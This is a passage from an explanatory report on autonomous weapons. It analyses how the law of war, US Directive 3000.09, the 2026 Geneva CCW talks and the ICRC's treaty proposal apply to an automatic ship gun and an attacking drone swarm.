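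These rules protect a side from its own software, but they don't reassure an enemy who can't see them. Altmann and Sauer point out that even if inspectors could examine the software, its owner could change it back within minutes. They suggest sealed recorders that store sensor data and human commands, so that investigators could later establish whether a person ordered an attack.

Separation is easier to verify because it concerns where forces are. At 40 m/s, a drone needs more than eight minutes to cross a 20 km separation zone. Both sides could use that time to check an alarm and consult a commander, though small drones launched secretly from inside the zone would take that time away. Altmann and Sauer also consider an agreement to limit or exclude contact between swarms and to exempt nuclear weapons from autonomous attack. They doubt that states would accept it, because it would require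 them to give up too much military capability.

A hotline can help in the hours after an exchange of fire, when leaders decide whether to treat the attack as an accident, but it can't stop an exchange that lasts 20 seconds. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the two countries' 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Countries would share information about the systems they deploy and notify each other when something goes wrong. He thinks the 1972 agreement mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict, and he expects a new one to work best in peacetime.

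A government would have difficulty proving that a software failure caused an attack, because one that had ordered the attack could make the same claim. Proving the failure might also require the government to reveal how its weapon works.

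## What law and policy require of human control

No treaty requires a person to approve each shot. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, sets rules for attacks with any weapon. The most detailed are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Türkiye haven't joined the protocol, but its basic rules also bind them as customary law. The parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, according to the summary in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

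What these rules require depends on the weapon and where it is used. The requirements for a Phalanx gun in automatic mode on a warship at sea may differ from those for the six drones that were to keep enemy tanks off a forest road until engineers had finished a bridge. If the drones also divide the targets among themselves, they form a swarm.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

The principle of distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The gun's crew can make most of this judgment before switching the gun to automatic, because almost everything that flies at a warship at missile speed is a missile. They still have to know whether any civilian aircraft are nearby, and keep checking while the gun is in that mode.

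Before launching a swarm, the staff can decide that a tank is a military object, since it is one wherever it stands. Other facts can change after launch. A troop carrier may become an ambulance, or the crew of a damaged tank may climb out to surrender, and attacking either would be unlawful. The staff therefore need either a person who can still see the target or sensors that can detect such changes.

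Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. On the open sea the gun's crew can judge this in advance, because shells that miss fall into the water. In a harbour the same shells could hit a ferry or a town, so the captain has to judge again before the ship enters port.

With the swarm, the answer depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose that one in 20 places where a tank might stop is beside a farmhouse with four people in it, and that a strike there would kill all four. Six strikes would kill 6 × 1/20 × 4 = 1.2 civilians on average. A commander who treats the whole mission as one attack can weigh 1.2 expected deaths against the lives of the engineers, and might lawfully launch. If each strike is a separate attack, then once a drone has found a tank beside a farmhouse, somebody has to weigh four deaths against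 destroying that one tank. The treaties were written for people who choose targets one at a time or in small groups, and they don't settle which reading applies to a swarm.

The duty of precaution applies to both the planning and the attack itself. Planners must do what is feasible to verify targets and must choose weapons and times that reduce harm to civilians. The protocol also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. Nobody can stop a burst from the gun in the last five seconds, but the crew can switch the gun out of automatic mode when an airliner approaches.

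If the swarm has no radio link, nothing can become apparent to anyone after launch. But the commander's duty to choose suitable means applies before launch, so the reading that he breaks no rule because he can't act on what he doesn't know seems too lenient. If he could have kept a link, or sent the drones one at a time after looking at fresh pictures, he has to explain why he didn't. He may have a good explanation if jamming made a link impossible and the tanks were about to kill the engineers.

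### Weapons reviews

States that joined the 1977 protocol must check whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has done so as a matter of policy since 1974. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes this legal review from two other American checks. Lawyers first determine whether the weapon could be used lawfully at all. In a separate review, senior officials decide whether an autonomous weapon meets Pentagon policy. Both reviews draw on the results of testing, which establishes what the weapon can do.

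A legal review assesses whether a weapon can be used lawfully, not whether a particular attack is lawful. Phalanx passes easily because it has an obvious lawful use. The swarm's drones would probably pass too, on the understanding that nobody sends them into a town. The reviewers also rely on facts about the software that may change, because developers retrain recognition models on recent footage, and even small changes to the data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. If testing takes three months and the developers retrain every two weeks, they will have produced six newer versions by the time the reviewers approve the one that was tested.

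Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside arms companies, so that the review takes place during development. This would catch problems earlier, when they are cheaper to fix, but it wouldn't shorten the tests themselves. A company could also decline the advice, since the scheme is voluntary.

In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered reviewers to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be plenty of time to review a gun that shoots at drones over a base, but it would be very short for a weapon whose lawfulness depends on how well it tells one vehicle from another.

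### Who answers for an unlawful strike

A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, whatever weapon they used, but individuals are harder to hold responsible. To convict someone of a war crime, prosecutors generally have to prove that the person meant to attack civilians or knowingly accepted the risk, and an honest mistake isn't a crime. Commanders are also responsible for crimes they should have prevented their subordinates from committing, but software isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime.

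The Pentagon holds "the human operator and the chain of command" responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool, an official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. This rules out blaming the machine but doesn't identify which person is to blame. Suppose one of the drones destroys a troop carrier that was serving as an ambulance. One officer chose the target types, another set the confidence threshold, engineers picked the training images and the commander approved the launch. If each of them acted reasonably on what they knew, none has committed a crime.

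Just Security raises the same problem with the example of a commander who approves a swarm attack on a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt down individual tanks and break the law in the process, it is unclear whether the commander is responsible.

The accountability gap also exists when people make every decision, as they did in the 2021 Kabul strike, for which the Pentagon punished nobody. But after that strike, investigators could ask the analysts what they had seen and why they had believed it. For a swarm, investigators would need stored sensor data and a record of why the software chose each target. Rules on record-keeping may therefore do more for accountability than general statements that humans remain responsible.

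### The American directive

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the most detailed public policy on autonomous weapons. Its central rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats described the vagueness as deliberate in 2016, because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and its surroundings.

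That argument is reasonable, because a crew that switches on an automatic gun over empty sea may exercise more judgement than an operator who presses a button for each of 30 drones without looking at them. But nobody outside the Pentagon can tell when a weapon falls short of the standard.

Other parts of the directive are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input. Operators must have a display they can understand and a clear way to switch functions off. Testing must include an enemy who adapts. The drones in the swarm would therefore have to stop at the edge of the strip and at 3:30 a.m., and someone would have to test beforehand what they do when the enemy jams them.

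Most autonomous weapons also need two rounds of senior approval. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development. Before it enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. Both rounds must be repeated if the algorithms, intended targets or expected surroundings change substantially.

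The exemption for defensive systems is narrower than usually described. Besides the conditions mentioned earlier (a supervisor, an urgent or saturation attack, and targets that aren't people), the weapon must defend a base, vehicle or ship with people on it. Phalanx meets all these conditions. A further exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships, where the operator is not in danger and may be far away. Exempt weapons still need the legal review.

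Pentagon officials often describe the policy as stricter than it is. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The text doesn't require this, and it includes a procedure for approving weapons that select targets without an operator. The swarm would therefore be permissible if the three officials approved it twice. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States doesn't currently authorise any fully autonomous weapon for attack. No report contradicts this, but the Pentagon hasn't confirmed it.

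### What changed in Washington in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the manual on how American forces choose what to attack. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This is a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. According to the chapter, the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

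A chapter about the future doesn't authorise anyone to use such a weapon now. The same document warns against relying too much on AI and makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever automated tool they use. The change still matters because staffs plan, train and buy equipment according to doctrine.

On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to rewrite Directive 3000.09. The new version hadn't appeared by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, and no release was publicly known by early December. Until the Pentagon issues a replacement, the 2023 text remains the policy.

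Congress may write some of the rules into law, which would bind later defence secretaries who could otherwise change the directive with a signature. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the yearly defence bill that would make the directive's review process a legal requirement. Autonomous weapons would have to allow supervision, give operators a way to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

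The Senate committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology, and its text leaves the meaning of "appropriate levels of human judgment" almost as open as the directive does. The text would also rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work against a realistic enemy, but the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update the directive but let it decide most of the content. The two chambers still have to agree on one text.

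An October audit by the Government Accountability Office suggests that guidance without legal force has limited effect. In the survey mentioned earlier, which covered ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, the agency also asked about six principles for responsible AI from 2021. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow them, but four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, KJZZ reports. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

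Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system, but this may only mean that those teams had looked for them. The staffing figure is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their own project.

The Pentagon is building an organisation to field such weapons faster. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for its first operations and 7 January as the deadline for giving the president a candidate for commander (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The president can create the command himself, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants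 may need new legislation (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). According to the memo, the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

The command wouldn't change any rule on human control, but it would give one organisation a strong interest in quick approval while the offices that test the weapons and teach the principles are short of money or staff.

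### Positions of other governments

Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in Geneva in September that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI and that Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should decide what form it takes. He also said autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war.

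China supported further rules for emerging technologies at the same meeting and asked for a mandate that all sides could accept, but didn't commit to a binding treaty. In 2018 it had backed a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. Among other things, the weapon would have to be impossible to switch off.

Britain welcomed the talks and wanted them to continue with legal, military and technical experts, but it too took no position on whether the result should be legally binding. Its 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, which leaves about as much room for interpretation as the American wording.

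On 29 October, Israel, the United States, Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a United Nations resolution calling for negotiations. The result was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the count is a matter of record. Israel's vote does not show what control it requires of its own forces.

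Ukraine still says that a human decides on every strike, but the automatic turrets around Kyiv suggest that it treats defence against machines differently from attacks on people.

### The talks in Geneva

States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, a group of government experts adopted a set of non-binding "elements" for a possible agreement.

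They include the first definition of lethal autonomous weapons that all parties have accepted, though the chair called it a working one. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, described a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Before the group adopted the final wording, the chair recorded the experts' understanding, in a session that the United Nations transcribed, that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A Phalanx would therefore seem to qualify even if its crew always kept it in manual mode. Under the Pentagon's categories, by contrast, the orders for using a weapon can change its category.

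The chair also explained that people can be said to have chosen a group of targets themselves if an officer has identified a particular formation, but not if the machine picks what to attack from a class of objects. A swarm sent to destroy "tanks on this road" would therefore count as autonomous. This reading suggests that the drones in Just Security's puzzle would also count as autonomous when they search for single tanks after the formation has scattered, because they are then choosing within a class.

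According to the elements, complying with the law requires control and human judgement. Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise these directly or indirectly, and Türkiye said for the record that the words don't require constant control of a weapon in every phase. So limits set before launch could be enough. Türkiye added that the wording creates no new legal duties and shouldn't become the basis of a treaty.

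The final text is weaker than the draft of July. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what disappeared at the insistence of Russia, the United States and others:

- references to the design and development of the weapons
- international law other than the law of war, which includes human rights law
- ethical considerations
- the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable

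According to IANS, The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on changes on the last day and also removed a requirement that humans review AI-identified military targets before an attack. The newspaper relied on documents and three people who knew about the closed session.

That review requirement would have affected the swarm most, because the swarm could hardly have met it without a radio link. If applied to every weapon, it would also have banned automatic mode on a ship's gun, so a version limited to attacks on the ground might have been easier to defend. Without traceability, investigators lose the records they would have used to establish why a drone attacked an ambulance. Predictability remains in part, and the chair told the September meeting that users must still be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances.

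France and the United States said afterwards that the experts had not yet settled how states should review a weapon whose software has changed. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. It wanted real negotiations because it thought another round of discussion wouldn't resolve the remaining disagreements.

The conference that could have started negotiations met from 16 to 20 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating rules, but the effort failed, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the parties settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The experts now have two years to draft an instrument and may recommend whether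 it should be binding, like a protocol, or only give guidance. According to Anews, the process has no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

Support for negotiations is broad. In October, 163 countries voted to negotiate "an instrument", without specifying that it must be binding. Halfway through the November conference, 98 states supported a binding one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Neither number is enough under the consensus rule. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out.

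### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has an official role in promoting the law of war, wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons, bans those aimed at people and restricts the rest. In August, its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed wording for the last two points. The wording would prohibit any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence or approach, or whose target description represents people. It would limit the remaining weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars.

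The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law, because it might kill civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons. A target's status can also change after launch. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time a drone finds it. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, avoids this problem.

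Opponents reply that existing law suffices. It is already illegal to attack civilians, the wounded or people who surrender, whatever the weapon. A ban on weapons whose effects nobody can limit would largely repeat the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons, and the ICRC itself describes that part of the draft as putting the older rule into practice. India warned in September against stigmatising new technologies. Russia argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and if it is right, a ban could lead to more deaths.

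The objection is fairly strong against a rule on unpredictable weapons, although a treaty could specify tests and records that the general rule lacks. It is weaker against the ban on weapons aimed at people, because that ban would forbid some attacks on soldiers that the law now permits. Supporters of the ban have to show that the extra protection justifies giving up those attacks. Their best argument is that no available sensor reliably recognises surrender. Russia's claim about reduced harm remains unproven because no one has made a fair comparison between people and machines.

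Existing law is also weak in practice because each government decides for itself, usually in secret, how much control "feasible precautions" demand, and an unlawful pattern becomes visible only after people have died. A clear prohibition is easier to teach to officers and engineers, but it would be about as hard to verify as a promise not to retaliate automatically, because whether a weapon attacks people can depend on its software.

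The table applies the main rules and proposals to the gun and the swarm.

| Rule or proposal | Automatic ship gun | Attacking swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Exempt from senior review while it has a supervisor and fires at missiles | Two rounds of senior approval |
| Senate committee's draft | The crew can supervise and stop it, but older guns may not record enough data | Hard to meet without a radio link |
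| Elements of September 2026 | Lawful if the crew understands its effects | Lawful on the same condition, which is harder to meet as the area and time grow |
| ICRC's ban on targeting people | No effect against missiles | Allows attacks on tanks, forbids attacks on infantry |
| ICRC's limit to objects military by nature | No effect against missiles | Allows tanks, forbids civilian trucks that carry ammunition |

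None of these rules would stop a crew from using the gun against missiles at sea. The ICRC's proposals would restrict attackers more. The test near Chasiv Yar, in which drones reportedly attacked whatever they found, would be illegal even if only soldiers had been in the area. Drones that hunt for supply trucks by themselves would also be illegal, unless they could tell army trucks from civilian trucks the army had borrowed.

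The ICRC's two additions would still permit an attack on the tank beside the farmhouse, because a tank is military by nature and the family isn't the target. Only a limit on where the drones may operate would protect the people inside. Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended that states use autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present, which would rule out using them near the farmhouse or on most roads in much of Europe.
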